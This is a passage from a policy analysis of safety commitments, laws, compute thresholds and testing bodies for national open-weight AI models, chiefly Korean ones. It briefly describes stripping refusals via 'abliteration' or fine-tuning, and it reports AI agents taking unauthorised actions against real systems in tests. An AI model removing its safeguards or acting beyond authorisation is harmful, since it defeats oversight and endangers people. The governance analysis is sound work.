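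The first K-EXAONE licence gave LG some legal control. It banned users from generating harmful content, and LG could end the licence of anyone who broke the rules. That user then had to destroy every copy and send written proof. A criminal would have ignored these terms, but a company with a reputation to protect might have complied. LG AI Research dropped the terms for K-EXAONE 2.0 and moved to the permissive Apache 2.0 licence "to further promote openness and adoption". Public policy also encouraged openness, as Korea's competition had given teams credit for plans to open up their models.

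A model's large size gives some protection against misuse, but not much. LG's instructions for running K-EXAONE 2.0 call for 16 Nvidia H200 chips, which few people own. Renting them would cost around $110 an hour at about the price Korea pays to rent chips for its competition, roughly $7 per chip an hour. The small models in the Seoul study can run on a single graphics card.

Open weights have safety benefits too. Outside researchers can test the exact model a ministry uses and retest it later. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), a study that used K-EXAONE to imitate Korean survey respondents, counts this as an advantage over hosted models, because open weights "can be pinned and rerun indefinitely". A ministry can also add its own filters and keep a version it trusts when the developer releases a worse one. The fact that published weights can't be withdrawn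 is a problem only if the model turns out to be dangerous, so testing before release matters more for K-EXAONE than for a model LG could withdraw.

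## Which developers have signed safety commitments

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so its promises about what it will do before release matter. The most detailed promises are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, including six from middle powers: Cohere in Canada, Mistral in France, Naver and Samsung Electronics in South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates.

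Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an analysis by METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) dates the last additions to February 2025.

### What the Seoul commitments require

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy in a database of AI policies, has the full text. A signatory promises to:

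1. assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company can reduce it, and check how close each model is to them;
3. explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing the model's behaviour or securing unreleased weights;
4. say what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy that model at all.

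The companies also agreed to publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

Each company chooses its own thresholds, so it could comply by setting them too high for any of its models to reach. Home governments may contribute to the thresholds and the testing "as appropriate". A signatory may change its approach if it publishes its reasons, and it may withhold commercially sensitive details. The text does not establish an inspector or set penalties.

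The commitments cover only frontier models, which the text defines as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Few domestic models come close. A.X K2 scored 35 on an index where the leader scored 63, so the commitments would not have covered it even if SK Telecom had signed. A middle-power signatory can reasonably say that it has never built a model they cover, but that is a poor excuse for not publishing a framework, because the commitment to publish had a deadline and the companies knew what kind of models they made when they signed.

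The text barely covers open weights. It mentions weights only as something to protect from theft while they are "unreleased". The rule against deploying a model above a threshold presumably also applies to publishing its weights, but the signatories did not agree to test open models more rigorously than models they could later withdraw.

### Which signatories published a framework

METR (2025) found twelve published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. Three of the six middle-power signatories (Naver, G42 and Cohere) had published one, while Mistral, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute were not on the list. Seven of the nine American companies that signed in May 2024 had published one. With so few companies, the difference could easily be due to chance.

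Mistral still had no framework on 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index does not cover Samsung or Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, so either could have published a framework since METR made its list. The latter matters more for domestic models because it makes the open Falcon series.

### Naver's and G42's thresholds

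Naver's original framework sorted AI systems into three classes. "Hyperscale" systems had no evaluation schedule. To reduce the risk of losing control of "frontier" systems, Naver (2024) planned to evaluate them every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold. It would decide later how often to evaluate "future" systems. Because larger models usually perform better, Naver suggested using computing power as a measure of performance.

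For misuse, Naver used a matrix that compares a system's purpose with how much it needs safeguards. In a case such as biochemical weapons, Naver would delay deployment until it had reduced the risk.

The sixfold rule specifies when Naver should test a model, but not which result would be unacceptable. It could still be useful, because Naver's 4,000 chips for Korea's cybersecurity model could perform six times the computation used to train A.X K2 in about five weeks. If Naver started from a model the size of A.X K2, the rule would require an evaluation long before the three months were up.

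Naver has since revised this framework. Edaily reports that version 2.0 extends the focus beyond individual models to AI services that use several, and that its criteria consider context as well as performance. Naver describes the new version's three parts as defining, assessing and managing risks. The wider scope makes sense for a company that puts AI into search and shopping. It adds less for the cybersecurity model, because the Korean ministry intends to make that model open source, and anyone could then run it outside Naver's services. The sixfold rule became most relevant around the time of the revision, which may or may not have kept it.

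G42's framework is closer to the Seoul text than Naver's and Cohere's on one important point. METR found that, of the three, only G42's sets conditions for halting development. Campos (2025) says in *The EU Code of Practice* that SaferAI, the risk-management organisation he founded, co-wrote G42's framework. SaferAI also ranks companies' safety frameworks, so its ranking is not an independent check on G42's.

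A promise to halt development is less effective when another developer has done most of the work. G42 helped build K2 Think on Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which has not signed the Seoul commitments. G42 could stop its own fine-tuning or decline to release the result, but Qwen's weights were already public. Any government that adapts a foreign model has the same problem, and for most of them the promises that matter are those of the base model's developer.

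### Mistral's release without a framework

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine AI companies. Mistral came last, scoring 0.33 out of 4.3. The institute says Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI.

Mistral's low grade may partly reflect how little the company discloses. Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, and the institute admits that it often cannot distinguish poor practices from limited disclosure. The institute also counts whether companies endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which many people would consider a political position rather than a safety practice. But whether Mistral had published a framework is a question of fact.

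Mistral's conduct in October 2026 was better than this record suggests. On 6 October, it opened a preview of the trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 but withheld the weights for about three weeks. During that time, cybersecurity companies, other vetted partners and state authorities tried to find the model's weaknesses, using a version with fewer restrictions and stronger cyber abilities. The Seoul commitments encourage this kind of outside testing, which is particularly useful before an irreversible release.

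However, Mistral announced at the start that it would release the weights by the end of the month. It did not say what test findings would make it cancel or delay the release. A company is supposed to set that threshold before it has a launch date to protect.

When Mistral released the model's weights, it reported that the model refused 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests, more than any other open model it had tested. Kimi K3 refused 94 percent. Mistral's result is encouraging for people who use the model as published, but an attacker can retrain it to stop refusing.

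Mistral can no longer easily claim that its models are too weak for the commitments to apply, at least in cybersecurity. Mistral says the preview ranked among the top five models in the world on an independent cyber index. On one of the tests, which requires reproducing and then patching a real software flaw, it scored 82 percent, the highest of any model. Its lead is partly due to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra refusing to do the task, which left them with scores near zero. But a model that does the task is still more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that refuses.

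### Korea's weaker pledge

South Korea co-hosted the summit that produced the Seoul commitments, but the three companies still in its national model competition, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, did not sign them. Naver signed them and published a safety framework. It later lost its place in the competition for using borrowed encoders, a reason unrelated to safety.

The day after the sixteen companies made their commitments, LG AI Research and SK Telecom signed a less demanding one, the Seoul Business Pledge. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development*, its 14 signatories also included Naver, Kakao, KT, Samsung, OpenAI and Google. They promised to work more closely with AI safety institutes and to help people identify AI-generated content, for example with watermarks. The article mentions no risk thresholds, safety framework or circumstances in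 which a company would hold back a model. It names 13 of the 14 signatories, and Upstage is not among them.

LG did not break a promise when it published K-EXAONE 2.0 without separate results for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. LG and SK Telecom did not necessarily refuse the stricter commitments. The organisers may never have asked them, and SK Telecom did not release A.X K1 until 19 months later.

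The 2024 list is generally a weak basis for judging domestic models, because governments have started most of their projects since then and nobody has updated the list to match. The original sixteen signatories include no developer from Türkiye, India, Japan, Singapore or Switzerland. Even in the Emirates, which has two signatories, the university that helped build both K2 Think and Jais 2 is not on the list.

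Naver, which has signed the Seoul commitments, leads the consortium building Korea's most sensitive project, the cybersecurity model. LG AI Research, which is contributing a model to the project, has not signed them.

### The European, Indian and French agreements

Of the three newer commitments open to developers, the European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, has the most signatories from middle powers. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Mistral, Cohere, Germany's Aleph Alpha and Italy's Domyn. None of the Korean or Emirati developers is on the list.

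Companies have a practical reason to sign the code, because following it is a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. But the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few developers whose models count as a systemic risk under the Act. For other developers, signing mainly means documenting the model and having a copyright policy, so a long list of European signatories is weak evidence of how many test for severe risks.

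Mistral may now be one of the few developers to have reached the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in training a model. It trained Mistral Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. If these were as fast as Naver's B200s, a training run of about five weeks would have reached the threshold.

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments of February 2026 have more signatories from the developing world but focus less on severe risks. The Asia Group, a consultancy, lists Cohere and four Indian developers (Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket) as signatories alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Fortune (2026) describes them as "a pair of safety commitments" and says they are voluntary. The first is about understanding real-world use of AI, especially its economic effects. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* lists the broader aims as equity,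 cultural diversity and meeting real needs. These aims are worthwhile, but Sarvam could achieve all of them without testing whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026, directly addresses severe risks. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine companies, including Mistral, Cohere and Domyn, and nine governments, including France, Canada, Britain and Japan. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, instead counts six countries and ten companies, adding Sakana AI. Neither list includes a developer or government from South Korea or the UAE.

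Signatories promise to disclose their models' known risks and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise to build ways to shut down models "within their control", including during training. The shutdown promise doesn't cover a copy of Mistral Large 4 on someone else's server, because that copy is outside Mistral's control.

Unlike the Seoul text, the declaration addresses open models. Developers acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards, including by "abliteration", a technique that edits a model's weights to suppress its refusals. They agree that it is important to address this danger without losing the benefits of open weights, but they do not agree on how. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. It sets no common risk limits and, unlike the Seoul commitments, does not ask companies to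 set their own.

The signatures of the main middle-power developers overlap less than one might expect:

| Developer | Seoul commitments | On METR's March 2025 list of frameworks | EU code | Delhi commitments | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere, Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral, France | Yes | No | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| G42, Emirates | Yes | Yes | No | Not named | No |
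| Technology Innovation Institute, Emirates | Yes | No | No | Not named | No |
| Naver, South Korea | Yes | Yes | No | Not named | No |
| Samsung, South Korea | Yes | No | No | Not named | No |
| LG AI Research and SK Telecom, South Korea | Weaker pledge only | No | No | Not named | No |
| Upstage, South Korea | No | No | No | Not named | No |
| Sarvam, India | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Only Cohere has signed all the safety commitments, and it trains its models largely as a private business. The companies that Korea is paying to build national models have signed the fewest.

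### Does signing predict safer conduct?

The Future of Life Institute's grades allow a rough comparison of nine companies. The five that signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework average about 1.8. Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, which signed but published no framework, average 0.6, no better than Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed and average 0.7.

Companies with a framework have a higher average partly because signing and having a good framework count toward the index score. Another explanation is that all five are large American companies that can afford safety teams, though one of them, xAI, still got an F.

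Tests of the models are a better guide, and they show no obvious benefit from signing among middle-power developers. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Upstage did about as well as OpenAI even though it had not signed. Naver and Mistral had signed, and Naver had even published a framework, but both were in the riskiest group, along with LG. This is only one benchmark, and it measures what models reveal under attack, while the Seoul commitments cover how companies decide whether to release them. Still, a ministry that chose a supplier from the signatories would have picked a worse model on this test than one that looked at the results.

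The Future of Life Institute finds that four leading laboratories, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model approaches a danger limit, in some cases because competitors might not pause. This may not violate the letter of the Seoul text, which lets signatories revise their approach. But a Korean or Emirati company that followed these laboratories as best practice would now adopt a weaker standard than the one it signed in 2024.

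Signing makes a company easier to criticise. Journalists, customers and governments can point out that Mistral promised a framework by February 2025 and did not deliver it. They cannot criticise LG on these grounds because it made no such promise. So far, there is little sign that breaking the promise has hurt Mistral.

Naver's cybersecurity model will be a harder test of the Seoul commitments than any of these, because it is meant to be both open and comparable to Mythos. If the commitments influence Naver's conduct, the company should say before releasing the weights which abilities would make the model too dangerous to publish, and then report whether the model has them.

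## What the law and the public testing bodies require

A law can require a developer to test its model and hand over the results, even if the developer never signed a voluntary commitment. Schwab and colleagues searched for such rules in the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, including France, Britain, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. They found hundreds of provisions on general-purpose AI, but very few that bind model developers.

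### How the researchers counted

Five researchers spent June and July 2026 going through official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites. They looked for provisions in four areas:

1. assessing risks that could disrupt a whole sector or cause serious harm;
2. evaluating models, or verifying what developers claim about them;
3. prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and monitoring for breaches;
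4. reporting serious incidents.

A provision is usually one section of a document, and the documents include statutes, guidance, strategies and unpassed bills. The researchers recorded an absence when they completed a search and found nothing, to distinguish countries with no rule from those nobody had checked. Outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction. The dataset has 382 provisions and 205 absences. The absences can't all be separate national gaps, because twenty jurisdictions and four areas make only 80 combinations. The researchers seem to have logged many of them for individual documents.

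Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil have 44 of those. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. The results for some of the governments that sponsor domestic models show how little the total number of provisions reveals:

| Jurisdiction | Provisions | Binding | Whom or what the binding ones cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 44 | 12 | Online safety and crime; no duties on model developers |
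| Emirates | 32 | 2 | Data protection in a Dubai financial free zone |
| Japan | 25 | 0 | None |
| India | 20 | 1 | Online platforms |
| South Korea | 16 | 8 | AI businesses, including developers |

Testing is the weakest area in legal terms. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, but only six are binding. Ninety of the 136 let an organisation assess itself. Only two mention testing whether a model helps people do harm they could not do without it. Incident reporting is thin too, with 27 provisions in total. In this sample, only EU law requires developers to report serious incidents. (The study does not cover the United States, where California has a similar rule for frontier developers.)

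According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU requires developers to evaluate their models, but its main text lists South Korea as an exception, citing Article 30 of the country's AI Basic Act. The official English headings, published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), fit the abstract better. Article 30's heading, "Support for verification and certification", sounds like help for companies that want a certificate. The duty is more likely to be in Article 32, "Obligation to ensure AI safety", which requires some developers to assess and reduce risks. That would be hard to do well without testing, but the requirement is still looser than the EU's, which specifies adversarial testing.

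### What the count cannot show

Schwab and colleagues coded what documents require and did not observe what companies or regulators do. A Japanese expert told them that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI requires suppliers to test systems before release and again after a major update. It binds only companies that sell to the government, but those are the companies a domestic model programme usually supports. In the Emirates, a bank that ignored the central bank's non-binding AI guidance would risk its licence.

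The count can also make a country's law look stronger than it is. A long statute with many sections scores higher than a short one that requires more. The researchers weren't fluent in Korean or Arabic and relied on AI translation, which they checked by translating the text back. They also based their four areas partly on the EU's own law, which helps explain why the EU covers them best.

The sample leaves out several countries with domestic models, including Türkiye (MAIN), Kazakhstan (AlemLLM), Thailand (Typhoon), Qatar (Fanar) and Saudi Arabia (ALLaM), so it doesn't cover the rules for these models in their home countries.

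A binding provision counts even if no model in the country is large enough for it to apply, as is the case with Korea's main safety duty.

### A.X K1 and the compute thresholds

SK Telecom's A.X K1, the company's first entry in the national competition, shows how the thresholds work. CNAS reports that it uses 33 billion parameters for each token and learned from about 10 trillion tokens. Each parameter needs roughly two operations to help predict a token and four more to work out how the weights should change, which makes six:

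6 × (33 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

The hardware allows a rough check on the amount of training compute. SK Telecom used between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days. If each chip managed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total would be between 2.6 × 10²⁴ and 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations. The company trained in a low-precision format that can double a chip's speed, but even twice the higher figure would be below 10²⁵.

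| Law | Compute threshold | A.X K1's share of it | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 20% | The developer may argue that its model is safe enough; the Commission may designate other models |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ | 2% | The model must also be state of the art and pose a severe risk |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | 10²⁶ | 2% | The main duties apply only to developers with large revenues |

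The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold carries "systemic risk", so the developer must test it adversarially, assess and reduce severe risks, and report serious incidents. Korea's duties for what its law calls high-performance AI apply only to models that meet three conditions, the first of which is a compute threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations falls between the two compute thresholds, so it would face the EU's strictest duties if its developer offered it there, but none of Korea's duties for high-performance AI.

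SK Telecom would need to train a model with A.X K1's design on about 50 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold and about 500 trillion to reach Korea's. The Korean government took its figure from an American national security memorandum. The Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that, according to the government, no model in Korea or abroad yet met the standard. A threshold that high made sense if the aim was to regulate the next generation of American models without burdening Korean companies, but it also leaves the models Korea is funding outside the country's main safety duty.

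The frontier project could change that. If its 10,000 chips are as fast as Nvidia's B200, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 130 days of continuous training, and would pass the EU's threshold in about 13 days.

The cybersecurity model is more worrying. Naver's 4,000 chips would take about 11 months to reach Korea's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the model will probably stay below it, even though the government wants it to perform like Mythos. Training compute is a particularly poor measure of risk here because developers can make a model much better at hacking by training it on the right data. The Korean ministry could publish the model's weights without the law ever having required the developer to assess what attackers might do with them.

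### Which duties apply below the thresholds

Korean developers below the threshold still have some duties, which depend on how the model is used. *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank on data policy, explains the main ones. A company that offers generative AI must tell users that they are dealing with AI and label the AI's output.

Stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation of the law's opening articles, lists the fields, which include health care, drinking water, nuclear safety, hiring, loans and decisions about public services. A company in one of these fields must have a risk management plan, explain results as far as technically possible, protect users, keep a human in charge and document all this.

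A hospital system built on A.X K1 could therefore be subject to many more requirements than an advertising tool built on the same weights. This is a sensible way to protect patients or job applicants, but it does little to stop someone who downloads the model to plan an attack, since that person is not running a regulated service.

The law requires developers only to "endeavor" to assess a high-impact product's effect on fundamental rights, but it also gives them a commercial reason to complete the assessment, because public agencies must give priority to assessed products. This may matter more than the fines to a developer that depends on government customers.

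The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $21,000), enough to rent one competition team's chips for a little over three hours. A developer that breaches the safety duty faces a fine only if it also ignores an order to correct the breach. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reported that the ministry would impose no fines for at least the first year and would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations.

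The law took effect in January 2026, but the ministry's notice detailing how developers should carry out the safety duty was still a draft in late August, when BSA (2026), a lobby group for software companies, asked the ministry to delay it until work on revising the law was complete. According to *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the draft covers risk assessment and incident management and sets deadlines for reports. If the ministry adopts the draft, Korea could join the EU and California in requiring some developers to report serious incidents.

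In the EU, the developer of a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also document the model and inform companies that build on it, unless it publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence. Most state-backed models have open weights, so a European one might need only the copyright policy and the data summary, neither of which involves testing the model for anything dangerous.

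### How the law treats fine-tuned models

Most countries with model projects adapt somebody else's model, which usually takes a small fraction of the compute used to train the original. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For A.X K1, that would be about 3.3 trillion more tokens, and few public projects are likely to train that much. The Emirati model Jais 2 was trained on fewer tokens in total.

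The one-third rule spares small developers from documenting a model they did not build, but compute is a bad measure of how much fine-tuning changes a model's safety. In the Seoul study, AI Sweden's version of Llama gave harmful answers 4.5 times as often as the original. A developer could weaken a model's refusals that much and still not count as its provider under the rule.

Korea's threshold refers to "cumulative" compute, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains. That could include the compute used to train the base model. If so, a Korean company that lightly adapted a very large foreign model might cross the threshold, while a company that trained a smaller model from scratch would not. If the base model's compute doesn't count, nearly everyone who adapts a model would be exempt. Under either reading, the model would still have to meet Korea's other two conditions.

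### The exclusions for defence and national security

The EU, South Korea and the Council of Europe all leave military AI out of their main AI rules, though in slightly different ways.

The EU AI Act exempts systems supplied "exclusively for military, defence, or national security purposes", according to *Step 2* (2024), a guide by the British law firm Browne Jacobson. The firm adds that both private companies and public bodies can claim the exemption.

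South Korea's law exempts AI developed and used "solely for national defense or national security". A presidential decree specifies what this includes, so the government can widen or narrow the exemption without going back to parliament. The civil society groups APC and Jinbonet (2025) say the exemption was one of the most disputed parts of the law.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, the only binding international treaty on the subject, excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security interests. The exclusion matters less here because the convention creates no special duties for general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues left the convention out of their count for that reason.

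They also left out all defence rules. Armed forces often work under unpublished instructions, so an outsider can't tell whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist. Some armies may test their models more thoroughly than any civilian regulator would require.

### Models with civilian and military users

The words "exclusively" and "solely" matter because many developers want both military and civilian customers. The preamble to the EU AI Act says that a system with both purposes is subject to the law. Cosine could not claim the exemption for Lumen Sovereign if it sold the model in the EU, because the model is meant for banks and telecoms companies as well as defence contractors. Havelsan would have the same problem if it sold MAIN to a civilian ministry there. It could probably claim the exemption for the copy of MAIN inside a warship's combat system.

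A.X K1 is harder to classify. SK Telecom published it for anyone to use, then worked with the defence ministry on versions for the four armed services. The public version is clearly a civilian product, but a version that only the army uses would probably be exempt, even if nearly all its weights were the same.

The exemption would then apply to the version most likely to need a separate test, since an army may want fewer refusals. This is partly hypothetical for A.X K1, which is below Korea's compute threshold anyway, but a much more capable model from the frontier project could raise the same issue.

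European courts may read the exemption more narrowly than arms companies would like. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that the EU's Court of Justice interprets security exceptions strictly. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 surveillance case, the court limited the exception to activities that governments carry out without involving private companies. If it took the same approach to AI, a company that trained a model for an army might still have to follow the Act. The drafters apparently tried to prevent this by applying the exemption to any "type of entity", but the court would have to decide whether that wording is enough.

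### Which middle powers have a testing body

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have a public body that evaluates AI models: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland and the EU. Only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. It can demand information from a developer, test a model itself, and order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. Withdrawing an open model would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

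The other ten bodies can only measure and advise. For example, if Britain's institute found that a model could help someone build a weapon, the institute could warn the developer and ministers but could not stop the release.

The Emirates, by contrast, have two AI authorities with enforcement powers, one dating only from June 2026, but the researchers found no public institute that tests models. This is an odd gap for a country with several state-backed developers.

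Ten governments belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including South Korea, Britain and the United States. Until recently it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) notes. Its members compare testing methods and have jointly tested the same models in several languages. The multilingual tests are useful to countries with domestic models, because a model can be much less safe in one language than in another. The network can't make a developer submit a model, and it doesn't approve releases.

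Kenya is a member even though it has no testing institute in the dataset, so membership does not show that a country can test models. Schwab and colleagues suggest that governments without powers of their own could share records of serious incidents with the EU's AI Office, which could then act against the developer. That would work best for models on sale in Europe and would do little about a national model that only Kenyans used.

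### South Korea's record: 42 models, none before release

South Korea's AI Safety Institute has tested 42 Korean and foreign models, some of them for offensive cyber skills. It tested all of them after release. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* reports that Korea has no legal or institutional channel for companies to submit unreleased models for inspection.

The science ministry replied that governments rarely publish test results for commercial models. By its count, Britain had published two, both jointly with the United States, while Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada, France and Australia had published none. That is a fair defence of Korea's openness, but it does not address the criticism about timing, which matters most for models with open weights. The ministry would not tell Money Today whether it planned to introduce earlier tests.

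The institute published its first results in December 2025, for Kanana Essence 1.5, a multimodal model from the internet company Kakao. Using its own tools, the institute found that Kanana scored higher on several safety benchmarks than Mistral 0.3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, according to MLex.

Both rivals were easy to beat. They had come out in mid-2024, about a year and a half before the results, and Mistral's models have also done badly in other safety tests. Five months after the results, the institute and Scale AI published *ROK-FORTRESS*, which placed a newer Kakao model, Kanana 2, in the riskiest group. The models and tests were different, so the results don't contradict each other. But a reader who saw only the December announcement would have had too favourable a view of Kakao's safety work.

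The ministry also has a conflict of interest. It pays for the national models, runs the competition between them, enforces the AI Basic Act and announces the institute's results. Officials who want the models to succeed might choose weak comparisons or publish only good results. *ROK-FORTRESS*, which the institute worked on, is evidence against this, since it reported poor results for three of the four Korean models.

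### British testing before release

Britain's AI Security Institute has no more legal power than Korea's, but it has done testing that Korea's has not. It has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to give it. Money Today describes a test in which an unreleased OpenAI model attempted a 32-stage attack on a simulated company network. The model completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

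Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely, since two successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. But the test showed before the launch that the model could sometimes do this, in time for OpenAI to add safeguards or limit who got access.

A new institute would struggle to match Britain's, which has access to the leading American laboratories' models and staff experienced in dangerous tests. Even these staff have trouble containing the models. In July 2026 the institute disclosed 19 cases, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. An institute that wanted to test Korea's cybersecurity model before release would therefore need secure facilities as well as the model's weights.

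Voluntary access also depends on the developer seeing some benefit. OpenAI gains expert advice and some goodwill from an important government. A smaller company might worry more about delay or an embarrassing result, and British law does not require Cosine to submit Lumen Sovereign for testing.

The United States is discussing a more formal version of the British approach. At a White House meeting, officials and company executives considered giving government testers up to 30 days with the most capable closed models before release. Money Today calls such testing compulsory for American companies, but its article describes a proposal and an existing programme in which five companies take part. Those at the meeting also discussed exempting open-weight models. There may be practical reasons for this, since open models have usually been weaker, but the exemption would still be wrong for safety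 because nobody can recall an open model if it does badly in a test after release.

If Korea copied the American proposal with that exception, early testing would not apply to most of its national models. The ministry lends developers chips worth tens of billions of won, and a simpler option would be to make the next loan conditional on giving the institute a month to test the finished model before anyone publishes the weights. This would need no compute threshold and probably no new law. The ministry could start with the cybersecurity model if it is willing to amend the contract.

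## Does a wider set of developers weaken safety norms?

Making Korea's chip loans conditional on a safety test would cost the ministry little, but it is worth doing only if domestic models can cause serious harm or change how other developers behave, and researchers disagree on both points.

### How more developers could weaken the norms

The simplest worry is that most developers of domestic models have not signed the Seoul commitments, so each new one adds to the group that has promised nothing about severe risks. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, also expects governments that want control of every input to AI to treat AI as a security asset, put it to more military uses and cooperate less, which gives other governments a reason to do the same. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, describe a similar loop, in which an arms race can start once a government focuses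 on its rivals' relative AI power. Their diagram is based on assumed causes, so it shows how a race could begin but not how likely one is.

Few governments seem to want the near-full independence that Frazier's argument depends on. Most of the infrastructure and model projects in CNAS's index have a foreign partner. Most of the national models in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* have open weights, although Frazier feared that national projects would crowd out open models.

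Competition could also loosen the thresholds at which developers act. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that when one company adopts a weaker threshold, others face pressure to match it. Weakening a threshold is easier when nobody can compare it with other companies' thresholds. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what the model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm to expect, and Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026. A newcomer such as Naver could pick the loosest wording and still say it has a threshold. The paper proposes a common minimum and a shared way to measure it.

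Anthropic has already changed its safety policy because of competition. It used to promise to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that promise in February, and Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if one careful company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it adds that this has not happened yet.

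Anthropic presumably had the other leading laboratories in mind as competitors. A.X K2 cannot force Anthropic to match its pace, because hardly any customer would see it as a substitute for Claude. A middle-power developer would have to be close to the frontier to do that, and Mistral comes closest, in cybersecurity.

A country with its own model might also refuse safety conditions that an American supplier attaches to access. Stanford FSI notes that domestic capacity may help deter a supplier from cutting a country off. The same capacity would make it easier to reject a supplier's conditions. This assumes the domestic model is good enough to fall back on.

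### How more developers could help

Building models trains people who can test them. Lu and colleagues argue that people learn to train models through practice, and some of that skill should carry over to evaluation, since an engineer who has fine-tuned a model knows how easily fine-tuning can weaken its refusals. This helps only if those engineers work for an organization that can act on what they find. Schwab and colleagues find that middle powers mostly build the capacity to observe models and place few duties on developers.

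If a developer publishes a model's training data as well as its weights, outside researchers can look for the documents that gave the model a dangerous ability, retrain it without them and see whether the ability disappears. Applying findings from a small model to a much larger one assumes that they still hold, which is doubtful for abilities that only large models have.

A government with a developer of its own may also care more about common rules. Schwab and colleagues doubt that middle powers acting individually can write treaties that bind the leading laboratories, but think they can build the "operational machinery" around such treaties. Forethought, a research organisation, wants middle powers to preserve their economic and military leverage and use it to secure a rule that a superintelligent AI must refuse to help the United States or China disempower them.

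These hopes depend on the government choosing rules for everyone over exemptions for its own company. France has done some of both. According to Frazier, officials promoted Mistral around the Paris summit of February 2025, and President Macron courted investors with a promise to "simplify" EU regulation. He later hosted the Paris Call on AI safety. Korea's record is less encouraging, because it set the threshold for its main safety duty so high that no Korean model reached it.

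### Whether a weak model adds any danger

The best objection to all this worry is that a terrorist has no use for a mediocre national model when a stronger Chinese one is free to download. Anterola and colleagues provide a way to make this precise. They estimate the yearly harm from one kind of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

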